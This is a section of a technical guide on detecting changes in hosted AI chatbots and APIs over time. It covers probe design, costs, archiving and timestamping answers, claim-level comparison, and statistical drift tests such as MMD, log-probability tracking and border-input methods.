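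OpenAI's price list for developers has a "ChatGPT" heading with a model name that programs can call, chat-latest. This model may serve as an intermediate step between the app and a pinned version, so a tester could track all three side by side. If only the app's answers changed, the cause would probably be in the software around the model.

A temporary chat keeps earlier conversations from affecting the answers, but other information about the account, such as its location or subscription, may still affect them. Companies also try out new versions on some users first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Testers may notice such a trial if they use two or three accounts with the same settings.

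The last control is a model that the testers have downloaded and run on their own computer, so its weights cannot change unless they change them. If its answers seem to drift, the cause is the testers' own scripts, scoring or hardware, and they should distrust any drift they found in the hosted models that week.

Even a downloaded control model can give different answers to the same prompt. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated the same prompts at temperature zero and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. The result was 0.09 for a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.24 for GPT-4o mini through the API, or about three and seven different answers in 30 runs. These were two different small models, so the gap may not be due to hosting. Testers should measure how much their downloaded model's answers vary before relying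 on it as a control.

### Wording, order and language

Testers need to keep everything they send to a model unchanged. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe AI Watchman, a system that asks models to repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and records refusals. They stored the revision numbers of 3,121 pages so that an edit on Wikipedia would not be mistaken for a change in the model.

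The settings need as much care as the questions. To save money, Cen and colleagues cut off every answer after 128 tokens. Models with search often began by restating the question and reached the limit before answering it, which made their answers look more alike than they were. It is better to state a length limit in the instructions and set the token cutoff far enough above it for the model to finish.

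Fixed wording makes answers from different months comparable, but it ties the result to one phrasing. In Nicholson's test, small rewordings raised the share of distinct answers at temperature zero to 0.27 for the local model and 0.57 for the hosted one. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. They measured where each model's neutral texts fell between its own texts for and against a position. Differences between prompts on the same topic, in the same language and for the same model accounted for 88% of the variance, and setting the temperature to zero did not change that. Their prompts also varied the genre and the aspect of the topic, so swapping synonyms alone would probably matter less. Still, a hundred repeats of one phrasing can't show how a model treats a subject in general. It is better to write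 three or four phrasings of each important question, keep them all fixed, and compare the answers to each only with earlier answers to the same phrasing.

When several questions share a conversation, their order affects the answers. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Gemini filled in a 36-item questionnaire on behalf of invented people, and shuffling the items raised average scores on the five-point questions by 0.05 to 0.30 points. Vasilyev, who put up to 55 items into two prompts and reshuffled them daily, attributes part of the day-to-day variation to order.

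The order of multiple-choice options can also affect answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the base model was small and larger ones may be less affected. The researchers addressed this by reversing the scale in half of the samples. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) similarly uses a frozen file of questions and both assignments of the answers to the letters A and B. Question-order effects are simpler to avoid, by asking one question per conversation. This is easy through an API but laborious in a chat product, where Vasilyev collected 16,500 judgments from those 600 chats by bundling questions. Testers who bundle questions should keep them in the same order throughout.

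Each language needs its own series. Setting aside the variation between prompts, Amayuelas and colleagues attribute 62% of the remaining differences to language and 12% to the choice of model. The effect of a language depended on the topic, so testers cannot correct for it by adding a constant. For example, Dai and colleagues report that in February 2025 DeepSeek refused to repeat a text about Taiwan in Chinese, English, Spanish and French, but not in Russian.

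For their Chinese series, Dai and colleagues translated the English pages instead of using Chinese Wikipedia, whose articles differ in content. A programme should also translate from English once, have a fluent speaker check the translation, and never retranslate. Because the wording then stays fixed, the translation cannot cause a change over time within one language, though it may still cause a gap between languages.

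### Repeats and rounds

Metaxa and Engler advise repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. The right number depends on how small a change the test should detect, but AI Watchman shows what can go wrong with a single query per round.

In September 2025 AI Watchman recorded a jump in GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion. Dai and colleagues then sent four of the prompts 100 times each. The model explicitly refused to repeat "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page that served as a control. The regular rounds had recorded no refusal for "Anti-abortion movements", but at a refusal rate of 75%, a single query would show no refusal one time in four. The reruns showed that refusals were frequent by then, but not how much the rate had risen. Measuring that requires repeated queries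 before the change as well as after it, and nobody had run these prompts 100 times in August.

How often a monitor runs determines which changes it can catch. The obsolete instructions that made Grok praise Hitler were live for 16 hours. A brief check at a random time each day would have had a two-in-three chance of falling within that period, and a weekly check about one in ten. Each round of AI Watchman took about ten days, so Dai and colleagues ran one every two weeks and dated each answer by the day its batch finished.

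A sensible compromise is to ask all the questions every week and a handful of them every day, with the daily repeats spread over 24 hours. Ten evenly spaced repeats are 2.4 hours apart. Dai and colleagues queried DeepSeek only during the eight hours a day when prices were discounted, which saved money but left the other 16 hours unobserved.

### A year's queries and their cost

A modest programme might have 40 questions: 16 fixed, 16 event-driven and 8 baseline. It asks each one 20 times a week at three hosted endpoints. It repeats the 32 non-baseline questions with search on, and again in a second language with search off. It also asks five of the fixed questions ten times a day.

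| Part | Calculation | Queries a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, search off | 40 × 20 × 52 × 3 | 124,800 | $480 |
| Weekly, search on | 32 × 20 × 52 × 3 | 99,840 | $2,880 |
| Weekly, second language | 32 × 20 × 52 × 3 | 99,840 | $380 |
| Daily check | 5 × 10 × 365 × 3 | 54,750 | $210 |
| Total | | 379,230 | about $4,000 |

These costs assume mid-priced models. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and OpenAI lists the same rates for GPT-6 Sol. Google will charge $1.50 and $7.50 for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 January 2027, twice its 2026 rates. The estimate allows 100 tokens per question and 400 tokens (about 300 words) per answer. With search on, it adds one search and 10,000 tokens of retrieved text, about four average web pages. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, and Google's free monthly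 allowance would cover this programme's searches.

Search accounts for nearly three quarters of the bill. Hidden reasoning could cost even more, since providers charge for the tokens a model uses to work on a problem before answering. An extra 2,000 tokens per answer would raise the total to about $10,900. The most capable models are also several times more expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. All three companies offer half-price batch processing, but the provider chooses when to run the requests, so it suits the weekly rounds without search but not the daily check. These figures exclude staff time, the chat-product tests and a computer for the downloaded model.

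Larger programmes soon become expensive. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 and used another $11,300 in donated credits on less than four months of queries, largely because they asked each election question in 22 versions. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year with one query per page, and that repeating queries could multiply this a hundredfold.

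But a set of 40 questions would probably have missed the pages on which AI Watchman found its abortion refusals. A small programme can reduce this weakness by asking 1,000 further questions each quarter, five times each and without search. This adds about $230 a year at the same prices, and it provides earlier answers for comparison if one of those subjects becomes contentious.

### Public and hidden questions

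Cen, Dai and Vasilyev all published their questions, so anyone can rerun them, object to a loaded phrase or find a mistake in a translation. Critics of a finding about political bias will want to do this, and they would have a good reason to dismiss the result if the questions were secret.

A provider could tune its model to the published questions, either by training on them directly or by writing a rule for the subjects they cover. This could also happen by accident if the questions and saved answers end up in web text collected for training. The monitored answers might then stay stable while answers to similar questions drifted, and a test whose questions are all public could not detect the difference.

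Keeping the questions private protects them only partly, because the provider receives every question the testers send and can easily find one that arrives 20 times a week in identical wording. Testers can still avoid supplying the questions as training material. Google, for example, uses content from the free tier of its API to improve its products, but not content from the paid tier.

Combining public and hidden questions gets most of the benefit of each. Of the 40 questions, 28 could be public and permanent and 12 hidden. Every quarter, the testers would retire three hidden questions, publish them with all the saved answers, and add three new ones, so each stays hidden for a year. To prove that they did not pick the questions after seeing the answers, they can publish a checksum of the hidden file before its first use. The file should include a long random string so that outsiders can't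 test guesses against the checksum.

The hidden questions can also test for tuning if the testers write some questions in closely matched pairs and randomly choose which one in each pair to publish. If answers to the published questions then improve but answers to their hidden counterparts do not, tuning or contamination is a likely explanation.

Rotating questions makes results from the hidden set harder to compare over time. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the hidden requests in March and 40% in April, after three of the 12 questions have changed. If the refusal rate was 20% on the retired questions and is 60% on their replacements, the replacements account for the entire rise, and the model may not have changed. Testers should therefore compare only the nine questions that ran in both months, and run new questions alongside the old ones for a quarter before the switch, which costs about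 $36 a year without search. Comparisons over several years then depend on a series of these overlaps, each with its own sampling noise, so the permanent public questions remain the better measure of slow drift.

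## Saving answers and comparing them claim by claim

Repeating a question for years is useful only if someone saves the earlier answers in a form that others can check. The Internet Archive, the non-profit library behind the Wayback Machine, has begun saving chatbot answers every day.

### The Internet Archive's chatbot collection

In November 2025, Gold reported for CNN in *Inside the old church where one trillion webpages are being saved* that Internet Archive staff were writing hundreds of questions and prompts a day based on the news, and recording them along with the chatbots' answers. The Archive was also saving the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, described the question project as an experiment in preserving how people get their news from chatbots. The Internet Archive's post of the same name (2025) shared CNN's video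 but added nothing about the method, and one reader asked for an explanation in the comments.

The Archive has since named the project Ask Me Twice. According to Graham's *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)* (2026), the description of a working session on 11 July 2026, the project sends a growing range of questions to many chatbots around the world, "frequently and as scheduled", sometimes with several exchanges in one session, and stores the results in the Wayback Machine. Graham called the project a work in progress and was looking for people to help.

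It is unclear whether the questions repeat. Gold's account of staff writing them from the news suggests that most are new, and neither Gold nor Graham mentions asking a question again in the same words. The project's name suggests repetition, but it would also fit a schedule of new questions every day.

If most questions are new, the collection will show how chatbots answered on a given day and how their answers about the same story differed. It will be a poor test for drift, because a question about that morning's court ruling has no earlier answers to compare. Sessions with several exchanges are even harder to compare, because the second question follows a first answer that varies between sessions.

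The Archive could serve both purposes at little extra cost. If it used 20 of each chatbot's daily queries to repeat one permanent question, with a different question for each day of the week, it would collect 20 answers to each of seven questions from every chatbot each week.

### What to save with each answer

A commenter on Slashdot's *The Internet Archive Now Captures AI-Generated Content* (2025) suggested archiving the prompts and the exact model version instead of the answers, so that anyone could regenerate them. Without the weights, outsiders can only save a hosted model's answers, along with everything a later reader would need to interpret them.

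| What to save | What a later reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, including earlier turns and any instructions the tester added | Whether the tester changed the question |
| Settings: temperature, length limit, reasoning effort, search on or off | Whether the tester's own settings explain a difference |
| Start and end time, in UTC | Whether the answer came before or after a news event or a known fault |
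| Country and network the request came from | Whether regional rules or local search results played a part |
| Account state: subscription, memory, custom instructions, language | Whether other users would have received a similar answer |
| Model name requested and model name returned | Whether an alias had moved to a newer model |
| Fingerprint and request ID, where the provider sends them | Whether the servers' configuration changed under the same model name |
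| Search queries, results and cited pages | Whether the web changed or the model did |
| The full answer, including refusals, errors and the reason it stopped | Whether a missing caveat was absent or cut off |
| A screenshot, for chat products | Which notices, labels and links surrounded the text |

Each saved answer should be stored with the exact wording of its prompt, not just a summary. *Just Asking Questions*, a study of how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories, published its full list of prompts, including "What are chemtrails?" and "Why are chemtrails so harmful?" The second question presupposes that the supposed chemical trails behind aircraft exist. If an archive recorded both prompts only as "asked about chemtrails", a difference in answers caused by switching from one to the other could be mistaken for drift.

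A fingerprint is a short code that identifies the configuration of the servers behind a response. OpenAI's Chat Completions API has a system_fingerprint field for it, though the field can be empty. A new value is a good reason to run extra tests, but it doesn't prove that the answers changed, because routine maintenance can also produce one. Even if the value stays the same, the provider may have added a new safety classifier. The request ID is useful in a dispute because the provider may be able to use it to find the exchange in its logs.

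For answers that rely on search, testers should save the text of the cited pages as well as their addresses, so that they can check later whether a cited page changed. Some search tools don't reveal the pages they retrieved but didn't cite, so testers can't rule out that one of those pages influenced the answer.

Testers should store each raw response and extract the readable text afterwards. If they discover that the extraction program has been dropping footnotes for three months, they can fix it and rerun it on the stored responses. They should also record the versions of their own software. *AI Response Archive*, a personal project that saved the answers of a downloaded model, documents the model file and the settings but not the exact version of the program that ran the model. That omission would matter for the downloaded control model described in the previous section, because a software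 update could change the model's answers while its weights stayed the same.

A year of questions, answers and retrieved pages from the programme costed earlier would probably take up less than 10 gigabytes, not counting screenshots.

### Proving that a file is old

The tester could have edited even a complete record, since it is a file on their own computer. A chatbot answer is as easy to fake as a tweet. In Current Affairs' *Who Will Save the Internet From Disappearing?*, the interviewer, Nathan Robinson, points out how easily anyone can fake a screenshot of a tweet by retyping the text.

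A cryptographic hash, a checksum designed to resist forgery, can help show that a saved answer has not been edited. SHA-256 produces a 64-character code for any file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The tester has to give the code to someone else early, because anyone who holds both the file and the code can edit the answer and calculate a new hash.

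Trusted timestamping does this with a standard protocol, RFC 3161. The tester's software calculates the hash of a capture and sends only the hash to a timestamping authority, a service that many certificate companies run. The authority adds the current time to the hash, signs the two together with its private key, and returns the result, called a token. Years later, a reader can recalculate the file's hash, compare it with the one in the token, and check the signature against the authority's public certificate. The authority never sees the answer, so timestamping doesn't reveal hidden probe questions.

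One token can cover a whole day's answers. The programme in the previous section makes about 1,000 queries on an average day, and its software can write the hashes of that day's captures into one list and have the list stamped. A reader can then check any single capture against the list. Testers should remove passwords and API keys before hashing, because a file censored later will no longer match its hash. They also need to renew the stamps before the authority's certificate expires or the hash function becomes unsafe, as happened to the older function SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

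However, a timestamp shows only that an answer existed by a certain date. A dishonest tester could save an answer in March, have it stamped in April and present it as April's answer. A tester could also stamp 60 answers and publish only the 20 that look most alarming. Both tricks are harder if the tester publishes the schedule in advance, numbers every query and stamps each day's full list, including failures. The tester would then have to explain any gap in the numbers.

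Copies held by several parties protect against loss as well as tampering. Gold reports that the Internet Archive keeps copies around the world, partly in case of fire or flood and partly because of political pressure on libraries. If a university and a newspaper each hold the same captures and one copy is edited, the hashes will no longer match. The partners should exchange the original files, in a format such as WARC, instead of crawling one another's public pages. *The Disintegration Loops* (2026), a blog post by the web archiving research group WS-DL, says that web archives can't properly archive one another, and compares the result to magnetic tape wearing down with each playing.

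### Proving that the provider sent it

Hashes, timestamps and extra copies show that a file has not changed since a certain date, but not that it was genuine to begin with. Someone could fabricate an answer, label it as Claude's or ChatGPT's, and have it timestamped.

Web archives have partly avoided this problem because they fetch the pages themselves. Graham told Current Affairs that the Archive supplies more than 500 affidavits a year to lawyers who want to use its captures in court. As far as he knows, courts have always accepted captures that came with an affidavit. Chris Freeland, a librarian at the Archive, said readers can use a page's address to check it on the live web or in an archive. A chatbot answer usually has no public address, so a reader has to rely on whoever asked the question.

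A saved recording of an ordinary encrypted web connection doesn't prove to anyone else what the provider's server sent. The encryption lets the tester's computer verify that it is connected to that server, but the two computers then protect their messages with keys they both hold, so the tester could make up a reply and encrypt it with the same keys.

Signed responses would solve this. The provider would hash the prompt, settings, model name, time and answer together, then sign the hash with its private key. Anyone could then verify the record with the provider's public key. The signature has to cover the prompt, or a tester could attach a real answer to a more innocent question. The provider would also have to keep its old public keys available for as long as people might want to check old answers. Signing would also benefit the provider, which could disown any supposed answer that lacked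 a signature.

A signature would prove where an answer came from, but not which model wrote it. If a company quietly altered the weights and kept the model's name, its signatures would remain valid. But outsiders would then have two sets of signed answers under the same name, and the company could not dismiss either as forged.

Testers can also get some of this assurance without the provider's cooperation. They can use a protocol such as TLSNotary, in which an independent notary holds part of the connection's keys, so the tester alone can't forge the server's reply. Readers then have to trust that the tester and the notary did not collude. Testers can also use the sharing feature in many chat products, which publishes a conversation on the provider's website. If the Wayback Machine captures that page, a third party has received the text from the provider's server. The shared page may leave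 out custom instructions or memory that affected the answer, so it is weaker evidence about what other users would see.

Many shared conversations have already been archived, mostly by accident. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 of them on the Internet Archive, and warns that users may not have realised they were making them public. These conversations are of little use for measuring drift because nobody planned the questions or controlled the accounts. A monitoring project could deliberately archive shared conversations from its own test accounts.

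Independent duplicate queries are probably the most practical remedy. A second organisation, with its own accounts and software, sends the same questions on the same days and timestamps its results before the two organisations compare them. Their answers won't match word for word because of sampling noise, so the second organisation can't confirm any particular answer. But if one finds a claim in 18 of 20 answers and the other finds it in 17 of 20, the result is unlikely to have been invented. Duplicate queries also expose honest mistakes, such as a wrong setting, that a signature wouldn't reveal.

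### Why a text diff fails

A diff is far less useful for chatbot answers than for web pages because random sampling varies the answers even when the model hasn't changed. The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* page lists a timeline of 879 captures of a vaccine-safety page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with only four distinct versions. An unchanged chatbot asked the same open question 879 times might give nearly 879 distinct answers.

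AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same?* shows how much a chatbot's answers can vary. It compared lists of dated events from several chatbots, each list with every other. Two ChatGPT lists had on average 18 events out of 100 in common, so a diff would have marked most of the list as changed. A ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14. Replacing ChatGPT with a competitor's model would therefore have added only slightly to the diff, and a modest update to ChatGPT would have been indistinguishable from the usual variation. A question about one fact leaves much less room for variation, but the wording still changes from answer to answer.

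Individual items in an answer can be much steadier than the whole answer. *AI Search Response Consistency*, a study by the search-marketing firm Detailed, put the same five questions to ChatGPT more than 100 times each. Only 23% of the answers recommended exactly the same brands, and 7% gave the same brands in the same order, but the study's score for how consistently individual brands recurred was 86%. Testers can compare facts and political statements in the same way if they first split each answer into separate claims.

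### Counting claims

A claim here is the smallest statement in an answer that could be true or false on its own. For example, one answer to the probe question "How many people died in Puerto Rico because of Hurricane Maria?" might read, "The official toll is 2,975, an estimate by researchers at George Washington University that replaced the government's earlier count of 64." This sentence contains three claims: the official toll, who estimated it, and the earlier count. If they were treated as one claim, an answer that gave the toll but left out the earlier count would wrongly be marked as missing both.

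Testers can draw up the list of claims from the first batch of answers. They need written rules for deciding whether an answer contains a claim, such as whether "about 3,000" counts as 2,975. The rules also need to cover answers that mention a claim only to reject it, which usually shouldn't count as containing the claim but can be recorded separately as rejections. When a new claim appears in a later batch, testers add it to the list and check the saved earlier answers for it too.

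The person or judge model (an AI model that classifies the answers) doing the coding should receive the answers in random order with the dates removed. Otherwise, someone who expects April's answers to be worse may read them less generously. A judge model should be a downloaded copy that stays fixed, and if the testers replace it, they should rescore all the old answers with the new one.

Suppose that testers asked the question 20 times in March and 20 times in April, each time in a new conversation, and obtained these invented results:

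| Claim | March (of 20) | April (of 20) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official toll is 2,975 | 20 | 19 | 1.0 |
| George Washington University researchers estimated it | 15 | 13 | 0.73 |
| The government's earlier count was 64 | 18 | 7 | 0.0008 |
| Donald Trump rejected the figure of 2,975 | 3 | 12 | 0.008 |

The last column comes from Fisher's exact test. For the earlier count of 64, the test starts from the fact that 25 of the 40 answers contain the claim. If the month made no difference, any 25 of the 40 answers would be equally likely to be the ones that contain it. There are about 40.2 billion ways to choose 25 answers from 40, and in about 15.5 million of them at least 18 of the 25 fall in March. Doubling that share, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives

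p = 2 × [C(20,18)·C(20,7) + C(20,19)·C(20,6) + C(20,20)·C(20,5)] / C(40,25) ≈ 0.0008

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An unchanged system would produce a gap this large about once in 1,300 comparisons. A fall from 18 to 14 would have given a p of 0.24, which is easily consistent with noise.

The table also shows which claims changed. April's answers still give the correct toll, so a test that checked only the number would have found no change. But most of them no longer mention that the government once counted 64 deaths, and a majority now report Trump's objection. The counts don't show whether this is an improvement or what caused it. If search was on, the saved search results may show that a new article about the dispute had risen to the top.

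Testers should check the length of the answers before drawing such conclusions. A new instruction to be brief, like the 100-word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026, could make many claims rarer at once without changing how the model treats the subject. Shorter answers alone would not explain the changes in this table, because one claim became more common.

Coding errors usually make a change look smaller instead of creating a false one, provided they are equally frequent in both months. If a judge model misses a claim in 10% of the answers that contain it and wrongly finds it in 5% of the others, it would report true rates of 90% and 35% as about 82% and 35%, shrinking the gap from 55 percentage points to 47. But the judge can create a false change if its error rate differs between months, perhaps because April's answers use vaguer language that it fails to recognise.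 Testers can detect this by checking a sample from each month by hand and comparing the error rates.

The p-value of 0.0008 is also only valid if the testers chose this claim before they saw April's answers. A programme that tracks ten claims for each of 40 questions makes 400 comparisons every month, and chance alone could produce a result this extreme in about one month in four. The simplest safeguard is to ask the same question another 20 times immediately and test only the claim that seemed to change.

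## Statistical tests that show a system has changed

Comparing answers claim by claim works best on subjects that the testers have thought about in advance. Testers can also compare two batches of answers, say 20 from March and 20 from April, and calculate how often one unchanged system would produce batches this different. These tests can reveal changes that nobody thought to put on a list of claims, but they reveal much less about what changed. The cheapest cost less than a dollar a year per endpoint.

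### The permutation test

A permutation test can use any number that measures how much two batches of answers differ, such as the gap between their average lengths. If the system did not change between March and April, any other division of the same 40 answers into two groups of 20 would have been equally likely. Software therefore divides all 40 answers at random into two new groups of 20, recalculates the gap, and repeats this about a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these divisions with a gap at least as large as the real one. Fisher's exact test, which the previous section applied to single claims, is a special case in which the divisions are simple enough to be counted rather than sampled.

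The test doesn't require knowing how a model's answers are distributed, but it assumes that the answers are interchangeable if the system hasn't changed. That is doubtful if the tester collected all the March answers on a quiet night and all the April answers on a busy afternoon. Spreading both batches over the day and the week reduces this problem. The batches must also be large enough. With three answers from each month, there are only 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three. Swapping the two groups always gives the same gap, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1.

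### Two measures of distance

Average length ignores content. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the texts themselves, using a rule called a kernel that scores how similar two texts are. If k is the kernel, X and X′ are two answers from the first batch, Y and Y′ are two answers from the second, and E stands for the average over all such pairs, then

MMD = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2·E[k(X, Y)]

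Answers from an unchanged system should resemble the other batch about as much as their own, which gives a result near zero. Suppose a model sums up a policy in two words, four times a month:

| March | April |
|---|---|
| clear failure | partial success |
| clear failure | partial success |
| clear failure | partial success |
| partial failure | partial failure |

The kernel here counts the positions at which two answers have the same word. Two March answers match at 1.5 positions on average, as do two April answers, but a March answer and an April answer match at only 0.5 on average. The MMD is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. Of the 70 ways to divide these eight answers into two groups of four, four give an MMD of 2 and none gives a larger one, so p is 4/70, or 0.057. The batches look obviously different, but eight answers are too few to rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

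Energy distance starts from differences instead of similarities. If d measures how far apart two answers are, then

energy distance = 2·E[d(X, Y)] − E[d(X, X′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

If d is the number of words that differ, the example gives 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5, which is again 2. The results match because energy distance is an MMD whose kernel comes from the distance, which *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves for a broad class of distances.

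The choice of kernel matters more than the choice between the two formulas. For example, one system might answer "clear failure" half the time and "partial success" the other half, while another splits its answers equally between "clear success" and "partial failure". Both systems use each word equally often in each position, so the word-matching kernel gives an MMD of zero, however many answers the tester collects. A kernel that counts only exact matches would easily distinguish the two systems, but it is useless for long answers because no two are identical.

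### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this approach for model APIs. To check which model an API serves, it compares a sample of the API's answers with a sample from a trusted reference. In the main experiment, models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. The kernel counted matching tokens by position, as in the example above. With these 250 answers per side, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of the models.

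The test also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test passages came from Wikipedia. Retraining a model for one purpose can therefore measurably change its output on unrelated text.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Because the models' weights are public, the researchers could run the originals themselves. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from the originals' at both full and 16-bit precision. They flagged 11 of the 31, including all of Perplexity's and none of Together AI's. On one task, the answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together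 AI. They disclosed this in the paper and stated that they had shared nothing with any provider before publication.

Testers outside OpenAI and Anthropic do not have the weights of GPT or Claude, so they cannot use methods such as the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which requires full access to a reference model. Model Equality Testing needs only samples, so testers can use saved answers from the same endpoint as the reference.

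Testers can learn more about the nature of a change by comparing one feature of the text at a time. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) generated thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with five older OpenAI models and scored each text for qualities such as sentiment and range of vocabulary. They compared the scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of March's answers and 30% of April's score below zero for sentiment, the gap at zero is 40 percentage points. A shift in sentiment is easier to interpret than an MMD of 0.03, but a test of sentiment will miss a change that affects only facts.

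Very simple questions can also identify a model. When asked to pick a random number, each language model tends to favour certain ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts, each offering a fixed choice of letters, numbers or colours, to check companies that resell access to other firms' models. An audit took 250 requests, cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and detected most substitutions among 16 models. But for some models, even minor changes to the settings made the test fail when the model was the same. The researchers therefore describe a failed test as evidence about the endpoint's behaviour, which may have changed for reasons other than a different model.

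### Log probability tracking

Text is a wasteful source of information about a model. A reply shows which token the software picked, but not whether that token had a 51% or a 99% chance. Some APIs return the probabilities as well, in the form of logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on them that works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20, depending on the provider).
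2. Collect a batch of such replies. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
3. Average each token's log probability over the batch, because rounding makes the values fluctuate slightly from request to request.
4. Compare two batches by taking the absolute difference between their averages for each token, then averaging these differences over all n tokens:

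S = (1/n) · Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the averages for token *i* in the two batches. A permutation test then gives a p-value for S.

A one-letter prompt is enough because most changes to a model alter nearly all its weights, which shifts the next-token probabilities after almost any text. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training on one conversation. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

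In 2025, the researchers used this method to follow 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending requests every hour for more than four months. They had no independent record of real changes to check against, so they set a strict alarm rule. Each hour they calculated S between the latest 24 replies and the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's running average over 100 values. If the logarithms are natural, an S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically differ by a factor of 2.7. The 12-standard-deviation threshold keeps endpoints that always fluctuate from raising constant alarms.

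The rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes were in open-weight models. Tracking more open models explains only part of this difference. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three changes in 11.3 of the 42.8 years of combined observation, or about one every four years per endpoint. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 years, or about one a year per endpoint. Many companies host the same open weights on their own software and hardware, and publishing the weights doesn't stop them from changing that software.

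Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and a rule this strict must also have missed smaller ones. The monitor recorded no change at OpenAI, so large shifts on the tracked endpoints are unlikely, but modest ones are possible.

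### Inputs on which two tokens are nearly tied

Most APIs do not return probabilities. Of 710 endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone.

A border input is a prompt after which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely next token. Under the formula for temperature in the first section, two tied tokens each have a 50% chance at any temperature above zero. Suppose a small change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its chance rises only to 50.25%, which no affordable test could detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. Low temperature therefore makes the change easier to detect with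 border inputs, but hides it with all other inputs because the same token leads before and after the change.

B3IT finds border inputs by sending very short random prompts to an endpoint three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision makes them common enough to find in practice. A search of up to 2,000 prompts found at least one border input on about three quarters of 131 endpoints. B3IT then sends five of these inputs 50 times each to establish a reference, and three times each at every later check.

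The simplest form of the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. With three answers per check, this would raise far too many false alarms, because three draws from two equally likely tokens miss one of them 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time. For live monitoring, the researchers instead used total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two sets. If the reference set is split evenly between two tokens, three identical answers give 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. They averaged this over the inputs and reported a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more.

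Eight of the 53 endpoints met this condition during 23 days of daily checks. One had a public explanation. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. However, the two studies used different alarm rules, and the researchers selected cheap endpoints for B3IT, so the rate is weak evidence about the leading companies' main models. Monitoring these endpoints hourly would cost about $0.52 each per year.

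Border inputs are specific to one model, so a monitor may have to search for new ones after each change it detects. The monitor must also see the first token the model generates. The method failed on two Amazon endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which comes before the visible answer.

### Behavioural fingerprints and e-values

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by using one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. Its system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 short requests and converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings together form a fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates the energy distance for each prompt, adds the distances and obtains a p-value from a permutation test.

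Stability Monitor takes a new fingerprint every few hours, so it has to test for changes repeatedly. An ordinary p-value is valid for one planned test. A tester who compares two fresh batches every day and raises the alarm at the first p-value below 0.05 has a 64% chance of a false alarm within 20 days, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Stability Monitor uses e-values to handle repeated testing.

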